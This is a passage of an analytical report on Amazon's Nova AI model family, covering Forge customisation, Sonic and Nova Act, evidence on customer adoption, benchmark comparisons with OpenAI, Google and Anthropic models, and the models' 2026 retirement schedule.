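|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A finished model | Examples of good answers | Adds little deep knowledge |
| Continued pretraining | A finished or pretrained model | The customer's documents | Forgetting |
| Nova Forge | A checkpoint from any stage | The customer's data and Amazon's | Subscription cost, dependence on AWS |
| Training from scratch | Nothing | Everything, supplied by the customer | Enormous cost |

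In practice, a customer worked through these steps:

1. The customer requested a subscription and waited for the Nova team to approve it, as AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* explains.
2. It chose a checkpoint. AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* recommends the pretrained one for companies with large amounts of unlabelled text, because the model learns new subjects most easily at that point. A mid-training checkpoint suits a medium amount.
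3. It uploaded its data, chose Amazon datasets to mix in, and trained the model on SageMaker AI, AWS's machine learning service.
4. It could then add reinforcement learning, using its own software to score the model's attempts at a task. For example, a robotics company could use a simulator that rewarded finished tasks and penalised collisions.
5. It imported the finished model into Bedrock, where only that customer could use it.

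At launch, customers could build on Nova 2 Lite and get early access to Pro and Omni. The subscription was hard to justify for a company that only wanted to use Pro. The million customer service requests a month would cost $39,000 a year in token charges, and the subscription would add $100,000.

### Did Forge work?

Early users reported good results, though AWS selected and published their accounts. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, said its custom version of Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on a test of function calls and by 16 points at writing new code for its own systems. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug developer, said its model was 20–50% better than Claude Sonnet 4 at predicting the properties of molecules. Reddit said it was replacing several content moderation models with one more accurate one, but gave no figures.

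None of these results shows that Forge was better than ordinary fine-tuning. The customers compared a model trained on their own data with a Claude model that was not, and any reasonable form of customisation might have beaten it. Nimbus credited supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, and Sony, which also reported beating larger models, credited reinforcement fine-tuning. Both methods come late in training, when Forge's early checkpoints matter least. A fair test would have compared a finished Nova model fine-tuned on a customer's data with one trained on the same data from an early checkpoint.

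Trilogy AI's *Is Nova Forge worth it?* makes the more basic objection that Forge sells known methods as a service. Trilogy's engineers built a small version of the same design with open-source tools and decided to keep using those tools instead of paying $100,000 a year for Forge. Because they did not test Forge itself, they could not show whether Amazon's data or checkpoints were better than free alternatives. Forge could still have been worth the money for companies without such engineers, because Amazon supplied the data, recipes and infrastructure.

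AWS later added evidence for the open-source side. By December 2026, it was offering on its Forge page to customise free models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, as well as Nova and Ergo. A chart there showed a fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters beating two Claude models at analysing energy markets.

### Nova 2 Sonic

Sonic was a speech-to-speech model for phone lines and voice assistants. Voice systems traditionally use one model to turn the caller's speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a third model to read it aloud. The text doesn't record the caller's tone. Sonic handled the whole conversation in one model, so it could respond to tone. In an Amazon demonstration of the first version, a customer planning a trip to Hawaii began to worry about the cost, and Sonic's voice became more reassuring. Nova 2 Sonic added Hindi and Portuguese to the original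 five languages, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic*. It could also keep talking while it looked something up, and some of its voices could switch languages mid-conversation.

AWS said that listeners "consistently" preferred Nova 2 Sonic to other leading models, but Amazon's own results were mixed. Raters preferred 12 of Sonic's 18 voices to OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. Sonic did best in Spanish and lost clearly in Hindi and Portuguese, the two new languages. Amazon also told raters to ignore the pause before each reply, which was Sonic's main weakness. Artificial Analysis measured a typical delay of 1.39 seconds for Sonic, compared with 0.98 for GPT-Realtime and 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Live. Sonic was the most accurate of the three at recognising speech in Common Voice recordings, with errors in 6.5% of words.

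### Nova Act and the 90% claim

Nova Act operated a web browser for the user, clicking buttons and filling in forms. It was useful for web software that had no API for other programs to use. Amazon released a preview in March 2025 and the full service on December 2. It ran on a version of Nova 2 Lite that Amazon trained by trial and error on hundreds of imitation websites, including travel sites and customer databases. Companies used it to test their own websites, copy data between systems and complete bookings. If Act got stuck, it could request a person's help.

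Amazon advertised that Act was 90% reliable on early customers' workflows. An earlier Amazon post, *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production*, describes this as end-to-end reliability, meaning that Act completed the whole job, not just a single click. This standard is demanding because an agent has to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to finish a 20-step job 90% of the time. But Amazon did not say how many customers, workflows or attempts the figure covered. Customers had also chosen and refined these jobs for Act, so the figure does not predict how it would do on an unfamiliar website. When REAL Bench, a test on copies of popular websites, appeared in 2025, no model completed more than about 41% of the tasks. Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* reports that Act outperformed other models on that test.

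A 90% success rate is enough for only some jobs. A company that uses Act to test its website can have someone check the one failure in ten. Sola Systems, an early customer, ran hundreds of thousands of workflows a month, including payments and medical records. At 90%, every 100,000 runs would leave 10,000 failures for people to find and fix. By July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* promised "high reliability" and no longer gave a percentage.

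## Who used Nova?

Nova's users were mainly businesses and software developers. In December 2025, Amazon said they included tens of thousands of companies, but it did not say how much those companies used the models or spent on them. Surveys suggest that Nova had a small share of the business market. Few members of the public chose Nova themselves, though many probably used it through Alexa without knowing.

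### Amazon's customer counts

On Amazon's earnings call in May 2025, CEO Andy Jassy said that thousands of customers were using Nova. By December, Amazon said that "tens of thousands of companies" were.

Amazon did not define "using", so it might have counted a company whose developer tried Nova for an afternoon the same as one that ran its whole call centre on it. Because Bedrock customers could try Nova for a few cents, far fewer companies may have relied on it than Amazon counted.

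Jassy made a stronger claim on July 31, 2025, when he told investors that Nova was now "the second most popular foundation model in Bedrock" (Investing.com, *Earnings call transcript*, 2025). Executives can face legal action for misleading investors, so his statement deserves more trust than an advertisement. But he did not say whether he was ranking models by customers, tokens or spending.

The choice between measuring tokens and revenue makes a big difference because Nova was so cheap. In the earlier customer service example, 95 requests to Nova Micro cost as much as one to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nova could therefore have been a strong second in tokens but ranked far lower in revenue.

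Jassy also seems to have counted the whole Nova family as one model. Bedrock did not yet offer OpenAI's models or Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic was presumably first, since Jassy called Claude 4 the fastest-growing model in Bedrock's history. Nova's second place therefore put it ahead of models from suppliers such as Meta, Mistral and Cohere among customers who had already chosen AWS.

A year later, Jassy left Nova out of his prepared remarks on the July 2026 call. He praised Bedrock, the coding tool Kiro and the office assistant Quick, and named 15 organisations that used Quick (Statementdog, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). That week the press reported that Amazon was winding down most of the Nova models. The omission shows that Nova was no longer a priority, but customers could still have been using it heavily.

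### Bedrock's growth

Amazon reported that customers' spending on Bedrock as a whole rose 170% in a single quarter in early 2026. Customers then spent more in the second quarter than in all previous quarters combined, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion*. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) said that Bedrock was processing nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier.

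Amazon did not break down any of these figures by model, so they cannot be attributed to Nova. Bedrock's token traffic grew 17-fold over that year, so Nova's would have had to grow 17-fold to keep its share. If Nova's traffic had only doubled, its share would have fallen by 88%.

Other companies' models probably produced most of the growth. The third-quarter results listed new Bedrock models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai, but none from Amazon. For much of the year, Amazon was also preparing to retire Premier, Canvas and Reel.

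### Nova inside Amazon

Prasad told Goldman at the launch that all of Amazon's internal teams could use Nova. Amazon has not said how many did. According to Progressive Grocer's *What's On the Mind of Amazon's Top Exec?*, Jassy said in his April 2025 letter to shareholders that Amazon was building more than 1,000 generative AI applications. That was not a count of Nova applications, since Amazon's developers also used other companies' models.

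Alexa+, the rebuilt voice assistant that Amazon announced in February 2025, may have been Nova's largest single use. It also ran on Claude, as the blog Climateer Investing reported in April 2025. When Amazon announced Alexa+, a spokesperson said that Nova had handled more than 70% of its conversations over the previous four weeks, including complex requests. Alexa+ was not yet open to the public, so the figure covers a test period, and Amazon may have changed the mix of models later.

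Alexa+ also used Nova Act, the browser agent, to carry out tasks on websites. On AWS's *Amazon Nova Customers* page, a product director for Alexa+ praised Nova Act's reliability.

Jassy said in July 2025 that millions of customers had access to Alexa+, and a year later that hundreds of millions were using "new Alexa experiences". Amazon does not appear to have updated the 70% figure, but if Nova still handled most conversations by then, far more people were using it through Alexa than through any outside company's product.

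It is also unclear how many people used Nova through Amazon's shopping assistant, which was first called Rufus and later combined with Alexa+ to make Alexa for Shopping. In November 2025, Amazon said that Rufus used Claude Sonnet, Nova and a custom model. More than 350 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the 12 months to July 2026. That figure is an upper limit on how many shoppers could have used Nova there, and it includes anyone who asked a single question.

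Kiro's growth is even weaker evidence that people used Nova. Jassy said that Kiro's usage tripled in the second quarter of 2026, but the tool ran on Claude models when Amazon launched it.

Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet business, used Nova Act to test its websites and apps before launch. Amazon said this cut weeks of engineering work to minutes, with "zero AI costs after initial runs". If later runs had no AI costs, they presumably did not call the model. Nova Act could therefore be very useful to a customer but receive little continuing traffic from them.

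### What named customers reported

The best evidence that companies found Nova useful comes from customers who let Amazon quote them by name. Some of them reported measured results:

| Customer | Product | Job | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Nova Premier | Interactive data analysis | Faster than other leading models and "nearly half the cost" |
| Siemens | Nova 2 | Search | 300% faster, 70% cheaper |
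| Trellix | Nova 2 | Classifying security threats | Accuracy up 39% |
| Bynder | Nova Multimodal Embeddings | Finding images, documents and videos | 85% average accuracy |
| Hertz | Nova Act | Testing its rental platform | Software delivery five times faster |

Slack had early access to Premier. In Amazon's launch post, Slack engineer Curtis Allen described tests of the model rather than a product that customers were already using. He put its cost at close to half that of other models, which he did not name. Premier's list price was 17% lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so Slack must have compared it with more expensive models or found that it needed fewer tokens for the same job.

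The results for Siemens and Trellix appear in AWS News Feed's *Migrate from Amazon Nova 1 to Amazon Nova 2 on Amazon Bedrock*, a summary of a guide that AWS wrote to persuade customers to upgrade. The summary gives no baseline figures, so the results are hard to interpret. If "300% faster" means four times the original speed, a search that took eight seconds would take two. Trellix's 39% could be a relative gain, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to 83%, or a gain in percentage points, which would raise it to 99%.

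Bynder, which makes software for managing companies' pictures and videos, ran its own tests of Nova Multimodal Embeddings, and the model scored 85%. AWS did not publish a rival's score on the same files, which a customer would need to choose between embedding models.

Hertz said that Nova Act cut software testing from weeks to hours. Automated testing often saves a lot of time over manual testing, whichever tool a company uses, so this result doesn't show that Nova Act worked better than the alternatives.

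Many other endorsements contained no results. Robinhood, a share-trading app, said it was excited to explore systems in which several AI agents work together. Snorkel AI, which helps companies prepare training data, said that Premier and Amazon's distillation service had "the potential to accelerate" its customers' work. Both companies made their statements on the day Premier launched, when they had little experience to report.

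Volkswagen's IT services company fine-tuned Nova Pro with the knowledge of the carmaker's marketing experts so that the model could judge whether an image fitted the brand's guidelines. The company said the model improved, but AWS's customer page does not give a figure.

That page quotes 11 people. Six were discussing Multimodal Embeddings, not the models that write text or hold conversations. One of the six, the head of Nomad Media, said his company had used a separate embedding model for each type of media before switching to this one. Another of the 11 was an Amazon employee, the product director of Alexa+.

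Amazon chose which customers to quote, and it had no reason to quote companies that tried Nova and rejected it. The testimonials are good evidence that Nova worked for some large companies on particular jobs, but they don't show how often it worked or how many of those companies still used it a year later.

### Surveys of the business market

Surveys can include companies that rejected Nova or never considered it. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, published two surveys in 2025 that estimated each supplier's share of the business market for language models. The table gives these estimates as percentages.

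| Published | People surveyed | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 150 technical leaders | 32 | 25 | 20 | 23 |
| December 2025 | 495 decision-makers at US companies | 40 | 27 | 21 | 12 |

In the July survey, Meta had 9%, DeepSeek had 1%, and Nova and the remaining models had 13% combined. By December, Nova, Meta and all the smaller suppliers had 12% combined, so Nova's own share must have been lower, perhaps much lower.

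Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, which came first in both surveys, so it had an interest in that result but less reason to understate Nova's share. The samples were also small, and the December survey covered only the United States. An error of a few points would matter little for Anthropic but could double or halve a small supplier's estimated share.

These surveys are compatible with Jassy's claim that Nova was second on Bedrock. The market Menlo surveyed included OpenAI and Google, whose main commercial models AWS did not sell in 2025. Nova could therefore rank ahead of most other suppliers on Bedrock and still have only a few percent of the whole market.

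Traffic figures from model-routing services are a poor guide to how much Nova was used. Services such as OpenRouter let developers use many companies' models through one account and publish how many tokens each model handles. Bedrock already offered AWS customers a similar choice of models, so the companies most likely to use Nova had little reason to use a router.

Jassy acknowledged at Nova's launch that Amazon's own staff preferred different models. In July 2026, when an analyst asked whether Amazon needed a leading model of its own, he described the range of models on Bedrock and added, "we use those models as well".

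### Why the public barely noticed Nova

The Next Web observed in *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* (2026) that Nova never became widely known to the public, unlike the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) wrote that Amazon's main value in AI had been as a data centre host, while it seemed "stuck on the sidelines" in developing models.

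Amazon sold Nova through Bedrock, whose customers put the model inside their own products, usually under their own brands. ASAPP, for example, used Nova Sonic in software for customer service call centres, so a caller might have a long conversation with Sonic and never learn that Amazon had made it.

Amazon had a public website for Nova, nova.amazon.com, which served more as a place to try the models sold through Bedrock than as a competitor to ChatGPT. When Premier launched in April 2025, the site was open to customers in the United States, and Amazon described it as a way to explore the models. By December, Amazon was directing people to a developer section of the site, where they could start building for free.

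OpenAI and Google reached the public directly. In October 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Amazon does not appear to have published a user count for the Nova site, though it would have had good reason to if the site had attracted even a tenth as many people.

The "tens of thousands of companies" that Amazon counted that December are not directly comparable with these figures, because one company can offer Nova to millions of people or use it only for an internal task. But a person who likes ChatGPT at home may ask for it at work, and Nova had no similar group of users to recommend it.

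Amazon's consumer brand for AI was Alexa. The company's shopping assistant had 350 million users over a year, a total similar in scale to the audiences for ChatGPT and Gemini, though OpenAI counted its users over a week. Many of Amazon's users were already customers before it added generative AI. They came to shop or to use an Echo speaker, and Amazon could change the model behind the answers without their noticing.

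### What would Nova's customers have spent?

Amazon does not appear to have published Nova's revenue, the number of tokens it processed, or how many companies used it regularly. Without at least one of these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Nova was a substantial business.

The number of customers is a poor guide to how much revenue Nova brought in, as a rough calculation shows. If 20,000 companies had each sent Nova the million customer service requests a month from the earlier example, together they would have spent about $26 million a year on Nova Lite or about $346 million on Nova Pro. AWS's AI business was bringing in more than $15 billion a year by early 2026, so Nova would have provided about 0.2% of that revenue if they had all used Lite and 2.3% if they had all used Pro.

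The true figure could be outside that range. A few very large customers could have spent more than all the others combined, and thousands of companies may have spent almost nothing after a first test. Amazon's own use would add many more requests but no sales to outside customers.

It is likely that many AWS customers tried Nova and that some built it into working products. In mid-2025 it was probably popular on Bedrock but had a small share of the wider market. There is much less evidence about 2026, when Bedrock grew fastest and Amazon stopped promoting Nova to investors.

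## Did Nova rival ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude?

Nova never rivalled ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in popularity, and its best model always trailed the leading model in overall ability. It came closest in December 2025, when Nova 2 Pro scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73. Nova's small models were more competitive because they were fast and cheap. Nova 2 Pro also shared first place in one customer service test.

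ChatGPT is an app that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, while Gemini and Claude are each the name of both an app and the models it runs on. Nova was a set of models rather than an app, so a fair test of its ability compares it with the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, regardless of how popular the apps are.

### What Reuters wrote

On July 28, 2026, Reuters reported that Amazon was winding down most of its Nova models, in a dispatch that Asharq Al-Awsat ran in full as *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*. Reuters wrote that Amazon, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had "struggled to generate a buzz around its Nova models".

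Most of the Reuters story summarises a Business Insider article, and Reuters marks those parts with phrases such as "the report said". The sentence about buzz has no such phrase, so the judgement is almost certainly Reuters's own. That judgement is about attention rather than ability, and Reuters gave no test scores. Reuters also named the three rival companies rather than ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

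That statement is hard to dispute if it is about popularity. *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure* (Wilkins, 2026), which covered the same news for the technology site Futurism, had the line "Wait, Amazon has AI models?" under its headline.

Nova was obscure partly because AWS itself had a low profile in AI. Axios observed that AWS was often missing from conversations about the best AI, even though it sold models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Even a better Nova might therefore have struggled for attention.

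Some critics went further than Reuters. Wilkins called Amazon's language models a bust, but he gave no measurements and misattributed Business Insider's report to Bloomberg. The blogger ndurner wrote in *Amazon Nova team disbanded?* that Nova was competitive on neither cost nor capability. Independent test results support much of this criticism for the large models but less of it for the small ones.

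### Nova's best scores and the leaders'

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm, runs the same tests on each model and combines the results into an index score. It replaces tests when the best models get close to full marks, so only scores from the same version of the index are comparable.

| Date | Measure | Nova's best model | Leading model | Gap | Nova's score as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
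| December 2024 | Index, 2024 version | Nova Pro, 75 | o1, 90 | 15 | 83% |
| April 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Nova Premier, 56.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84.0% | 27 | 68% |
| December 2025 | Index, version 3.0 | Nova 2 Pro, 62 | Gemini 3 Pro, 73 | 11 | 85% |
| Early 2026 | Index, version 4.0 | Nova 2 Pro, 36 | GPT-5.2, 50 | 14 | 72% |
| April 2026 | Index, version 4.0 | Nova 2 Pro, 36 | At least 57 | At least 21 | At most 63% |

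The April 2025 row uses a single science test instead of the index. Artificial Analysis measured Premier's score and Google measured Gemini's, so the two companies may have used different prompts. Different prompts could explain a few points of the gap, but not 27.

The 2024 index covered only academic subjects and coding. Its leader, o1, was a reasoning model. Nova Pro scored much closer to models that answered directly, such as GPT-4o. Nova Premier still lacked reasoning in April 2025, when most of Amazon's main rivals had it.

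Nova 2 closed much of the gap. Version 3.0 of the index, in use when Amazon announced Nova 2, combined ten tests, including exam questions, competition mathematics, programming, following instructions, reading long documents, and agent tasks in which the model has to use software. According to *Amazon Steps Forward*, Nova 2 Pro scored 62 with reasoning set to medium, and Artificial Analysis had not yet tested the high setting. The model's best score may have been a little higher.

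Aigazine, a small AI news site, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released later that month, both scored 73 and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. Nova 2 Pro was therefore eight points behind Anthropic's best model and 11 behind Google's and OpenAI's.

### Why the gap widened in 2026

Part of the change in early 2026 came from harder tests. Artificial Analysis dropped three on which many models now did well: AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench. It replaced them with these:

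- AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong guesses
- GDPval-AA, which sets tasks from real occupations
- CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, of which the best model solved less than 12%

Version 4.0 gave equal weight to four categories: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability. The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48.

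Nova 2 Pro scored 36 on this version and Premier scored 19, according to LabIndex's *Amazon Nova 2*, an independent tracking page. With the change of tests, Nova 2 Pro's score fell 42% and Gemini 3 Pro's fell 34%. The gap between them barely changed, from 11 points to 12.

Whether the new tests exposed a weakness in Nova therefore depends on how one measures the gap. The proportional drop suggests that the older tests made Nova 2 Pro look slightly better than it was. Its 92.3% on AIME, reported by Amazon, was one of its best scores, but a test on which several models score above 90% reveals little difference between them.

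The larger change came from new rivals. In April 2026, the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko recorded a score of 57.28 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked third. That put Nova 2 Pro at least 21 points behind the leader. Amazon had released no stronger Nova model in the meantime, so the gap in mid-2026 was probably at least as wide.

By August, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.3.2 and estimated Nova 2 Pro's score at 14. The score was down from 36 because the newer version included harder tests of office work and automation, such as AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA. The leaders' scores on version 4.0 therefore can't be used to judge how far ahead they were on version 4.3.2.

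On version 4.0, Amazon's best score nearly tripled in a year, from 13 for Nova Pro to 19 for Premier and then 36 for Nova 2 Pro. Amazon still did not catch companies whose models were also improving quickly.

Even those figures make Nova look stronger than it was for most customers, because Nova 2 Pro never became generally available, though Nova 2 Lite did. Design for Online's *Nova 2.0 Omni (medium)* gives a score of 28 for Omni, which was about as capable as Lite in Amazon's tests. If Lite scored about the same, the best Nova model that an ordinary Bedrock customer could use in April 2026 had roughly half the leader's score.

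When people voted on pictures and videos, OpenAI's and Google's models also came out ahead of Nova's.

### The tests in which Nova led

Nova 2 Pro's best independent result was on τ²-bench's telecoms customer service test. *Amazon Steps Forward* reported that it scored 93%, tying for first place with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, it scored 79%, ahead of GPT-5.1 (73%) and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2 (72%).

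These skills are useful in a model for businesses. A company that automates customer service needs software that follows its refund policy every time, and may not care whether it can do graduate physics. But Kimi K2 Thinking had the same telecoms score and open weights, so a company could download it and run it itself.

The two good results also imply that Nova 2 Pro was further behind on everything else than its index score suggests. Suppose that the ten tests in version 3.0 counted equally. An 11-point gap in the average is then 110 points across all ten tests. Nova 2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by about 6 points on the telecoms test and 9 on IFBench. To end up 110 points behind, it must have lost the other eight tests by a combined 125 points, or

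(110 + 6 + 9) ÷ 8 ≈ 16 points per test

Omni's independent results show where some of those points may have gone. It scored 89.7% on AIME and 80.4% on the telecoms test, but only 4.5% on Terminal-Bench Hard, in which a model completes difficult jobs by typing commands into a computer. Amazon's own tests found a similar weakness in Nova 2 Pro, which was far behind its rivals at fixing software faults. These weaknesses mattered because coding was by then one of the main things businesses bought AI for.

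The same results suggest that Amazon reported its scores honestly, though it presented them in a way that favored Nova. For Omni, Artificial Analysis's scores were within half a point of Amazon's on MMLU-Pro and the telecoms test, and within three points on AIME.

The evidence for Nova Pro's lead on the long-video test LVBench in December 2024 was also partly independent, because two of the rivals' scores came from the benchmark's own leaderboard.

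### Small models and flagships

Nova's smallest model compared better with its competitors than its larger ones did. Artificial Analysis rates each model from one to four against others in the same price range. It calculates a model's price by assuming three input tokens for every output token:

blended price = (3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4

By this calculation, Nova Micro costs $0.06 per million tokens and Nova Pro costs $1.40. Micro therefore competes with models under $0.15, and Pro with models over $1. The table shows how each did in spring 2026.

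| | Nova Micro | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Index score (version 4.0) | 10 | 13 |
| Rating for intelligence | 3 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Rating for price | 4 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Blended price per million tokens | $0.06 | $1.40 |

Micro also got full marks for speed, at 285 tokens a second, in Artificial Analysis' *Nova Micro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. It was weak by 2026 standards, but so were most other models at that price, and it had become faster since launch.

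Pro cost about 23 times as much as Micro and scored three points more. Artificial Analysis' *Nova Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* placed Pro among the least intelligent models but described it as well priced for its group, which consisted of models that did not use reasoning and cost more than $1. Pro's token prices were 60% below the group's average, and its score was about 40% below the group's average of 22.

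The comparison puts Nova Pro at a disadvantage because it was by then 16 months old and the other models were much newer. At launch, it had scored close to GPT-4o at about a third of the price. But Amazon still sold it at its original price in 2026, when customers could choose newer models. Artificial Analysis advised them to consider Nova 2 Pro instead, though most of them could not buy it.

In June 2026, Design for Online ranked Nova Pro 260th of 378 models for intelligence and 258th of 289 for agent tasks. It found Pro cheaper than only 27% of comparable models. The same price could look competitive in Artificial Analysis's earlier comparison because the other models in it were also fairly expensive.

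Nova 2 Lite was no longer cheaper than Google's equivalent, but it scored well enough to be a reasonable choice in its class, which Amazon's flagship models rarely were in theirs.

### What Amazon's AI chief said

In June 2026, Amazon largely conceded that its flagship models trailed the leading ones. Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of its AI models, chips and quantum computing, told CNBC that its models "haven't been at the very frontier for the very largest, most demanding workloads". Stan (2026) reported the interview for The Next Web in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*.

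Shorter versions of the quotation stop at "frontier" and omit an important qualification. DeSantis admitted that Nova was behind on the hardest work but didn't rule out that it might be competitive on easier work. That fits Nova Micro's results and Nova 2 Pro's telecoms score. It fits the older Nova Pro less well, because that model also scored poorly against others of a similar price.

DeSantis said he hoped that Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year". Stan described this as a hope to close the gap within a year, which is a stronger goal, because a company with the fifth-best model can still be in the conversation.

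His admission is good evidence because he had strong commercial reasons to say the opposite. His forecast deserves less weight. He expected Amazon's custom chips, data and the size of its cloud business to help it catch up, but Amazon already had all of these while building Nova.

### Should a cheap supplier have to match the best?

These comparisons are arguably the wrong standard for Nova. Most business requests are routine, and a company that sorts emails or extracts dates from invoices would waste money on the best model in the world. On this view, Nova was one inexpensive option in AWS's range, and customers with harder problems could choose Claude, which AWS also offered. Goldman's article in Fortune (2024) described Nova as probably the cheapest option for outside developers.

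The cost of running the tests gives some support to this view. Artificial Analysis spent about $201 running Nova Pro through version 4.0 of its index. The Decoder put the cost at $988 for Gemini 3 Pro, $1,510 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $2,322 for GPT-5.2. A customer whose task Nova Pro could do reliably would have spent far more than necessary on any of the other three.

Whether a cheap model saves money overall depends on how often it fails and what each failure costs. In the earlier customer service example, one request cost $0.00144 on Nova Pro and $0.006 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a saving of $0.00456. The cheaper model stops being worthwhile when

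extra failure rate × cost of a failure > saving per request

If each mistake takes $2 worth of an employee's time to fix, which is roughly the case for refunds, Nova Pro's saving disappears once it makes one more mistake than Claude in every 440 requests. If a mistake costs only two cents, which is roughly the case for photo captions, Nova Pro can make 23 more mistakes than Claude in every 100 requests before the company loses money.

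A model with a low overall score can still be the right choice for work in which mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Index scores do not show how often a model fails at a particular company's task, so customers had to test that themselves.

The argument that Nova's low prices made up for its weaker performance works best for Micro and the first Lite, which were among the cheapest models of their kind in 2024. It works badly for Premier, which cost more than GPT-4.1 and scored lower on most of the tests that Amazon and OpenAI both reported. It also works badly for Nova 2 Pro, which was weaker than GPT-5.1 but had the same token prices.

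Amazon also marketed Nova as a frontier family. It advertised "frontier intelligence" at the launch, and a year later Amazon (2025) announced "four new frontier Nova models" and promised industry-leading value for money. Nova 2 Lite and Sonic could have been respectable products without that word, but Amazon used it and so invited customers to compare the whole family with the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each time, Nova fell short of them in overall ability.

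## Which models were retired in 2026, and what happened to their users?

Amazon retired four Nova models in September 2026: Premier, the first Sonic, Canvas and Reel. Customers had six months' notice. Those using Premier and Sonic could move to newer Nova models, but Amazon had no image or video generator of its own to replace Canvas or Reel.

In July, Business Insider reported that Amazon had also cut back development on Premier, Canvas, Reel and Omni. Much of the coverage conflated this internal decision with the public retirement schedule, although Omni had no retirement date and Sonic was not on Business Insider's list.

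### The schedule

AWS retires a model in two steps. It first gives the model "Legacy" status, which means that it has set a date for removal, and then removes it on its end-of-life date. This was the schedule for Nova that AWS had published by May 2026:

| Model | Legacy from | End of life | AWS regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | March 13 | September 14 | Virginia, Ohio, Oregon |
| Nova Sonic (first version) | March 13 | September 14 | Virginia, Stockholm, Tokyo |
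| Nova Canvas | March 30 | September 30 | Virginia, Ireland, Tokyo |
| Nova Reel 1.0 | March 30 | September 30 | Virginia, Ireland, Tokyo |
| Nova Reel 1.1 | March 30 | September 30 | Virginia |

Premier had been on sale for less than 11 months when Amazon moved it to Legacy status. The same schedule listed June 30 as the end-of-life date for Titan Image Generator v2, which belonged to Amazon's older family of models.

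### What Legacy status meant for customers

AWS keeps a model on Bedrock for at least 12 months, including at least six months as Legacy. During the Legacy period, only existing customers can use the model.

Existing customers may also lose access if they send no requests for 15 days. A company that used Premier only to summarise its accounts once a month, or as a backup for when another model failed, could therefore have lost access well before September.

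Customers could keep using their existing custom models and reserved computing capacity for a Legacy model, but they could not start new fine-tuning jobs on it or reserve more capacity. AWS did not move anyone to a replacement automatically, so each customer had to change its software before the end-of-life date. After that date, only customers with a private arrangement could keep using the model.

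AWS's rules also let a model's maker raise the price once the model has spent three months in Legacy status, when it can enter a phase AWS calls public extended access. The schedule gave no start date for this phase for any Nova model, so Nova customers probably paid the normal price until the models were retired.

### "Keep the lights on"

Business Insider published its report on July 28. According to eWeek, Amazon employees described Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel as being in "keep the lights on" mode, an engineering term for products that a company maintains but no longer invests much in. Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Forge and Act were to continue.

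| Model | Public status on July 28 | Reported internal status |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Legacy, ending September 14 | KTLO |
| Nova Canvas and Reel | Legacy, ending September 30 | KTLO |
| Nova 2 Omni | Preview, no end date | KTLO |
| Nova Sonic (first version) | Legacy, ending September 14 | Not mentioned |
| Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic | Active | Continuing |

Some coverage made it sound as if the models would remain available for longer than they would. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* said they would "stay online" for existing customers, and The Next Web said much the same. KTLO normally means that, but Premier had only 48 days left and Canvas and Reel had 64. Asharq Al-Awsat, by contrast, reported that Amazon had "begun deprecating" all four models, which could suggest that Omni also had a shutdown date. eWeek explained the difference two days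 after the report.

An Amazon spokesperson replied that "AI models remain one of the most important things we're working on". According to 李's Chinese account of the report, *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*, Amazon also promised to support models that customers relied on and to give those customers clear migration paths. MediaPost's *Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (2026) also mentions migration paths. In the remarks these outlets published, the spokesperson did not dispute the list of models in KTLO mode. 李 also relayed complaints from several employees that Amazon had shared little about its plans for Nova, and that they were unsure where the products were heading.

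### What became of Omni?

Amazon appears to have stopped offering Omni without announcing it. Its public guide to the Nova family, updated on October 22, covers Micro, Nova 2 Lite, Pro, Nova 2.5 Sonic, Multimodal Embeddings, Forge and Act. The guide does not include Omni or Nova 2 Pro, the two models that never left preview. Both were also missing from AWS's Bedrock catalogue, *Models at a glance*, in early November.

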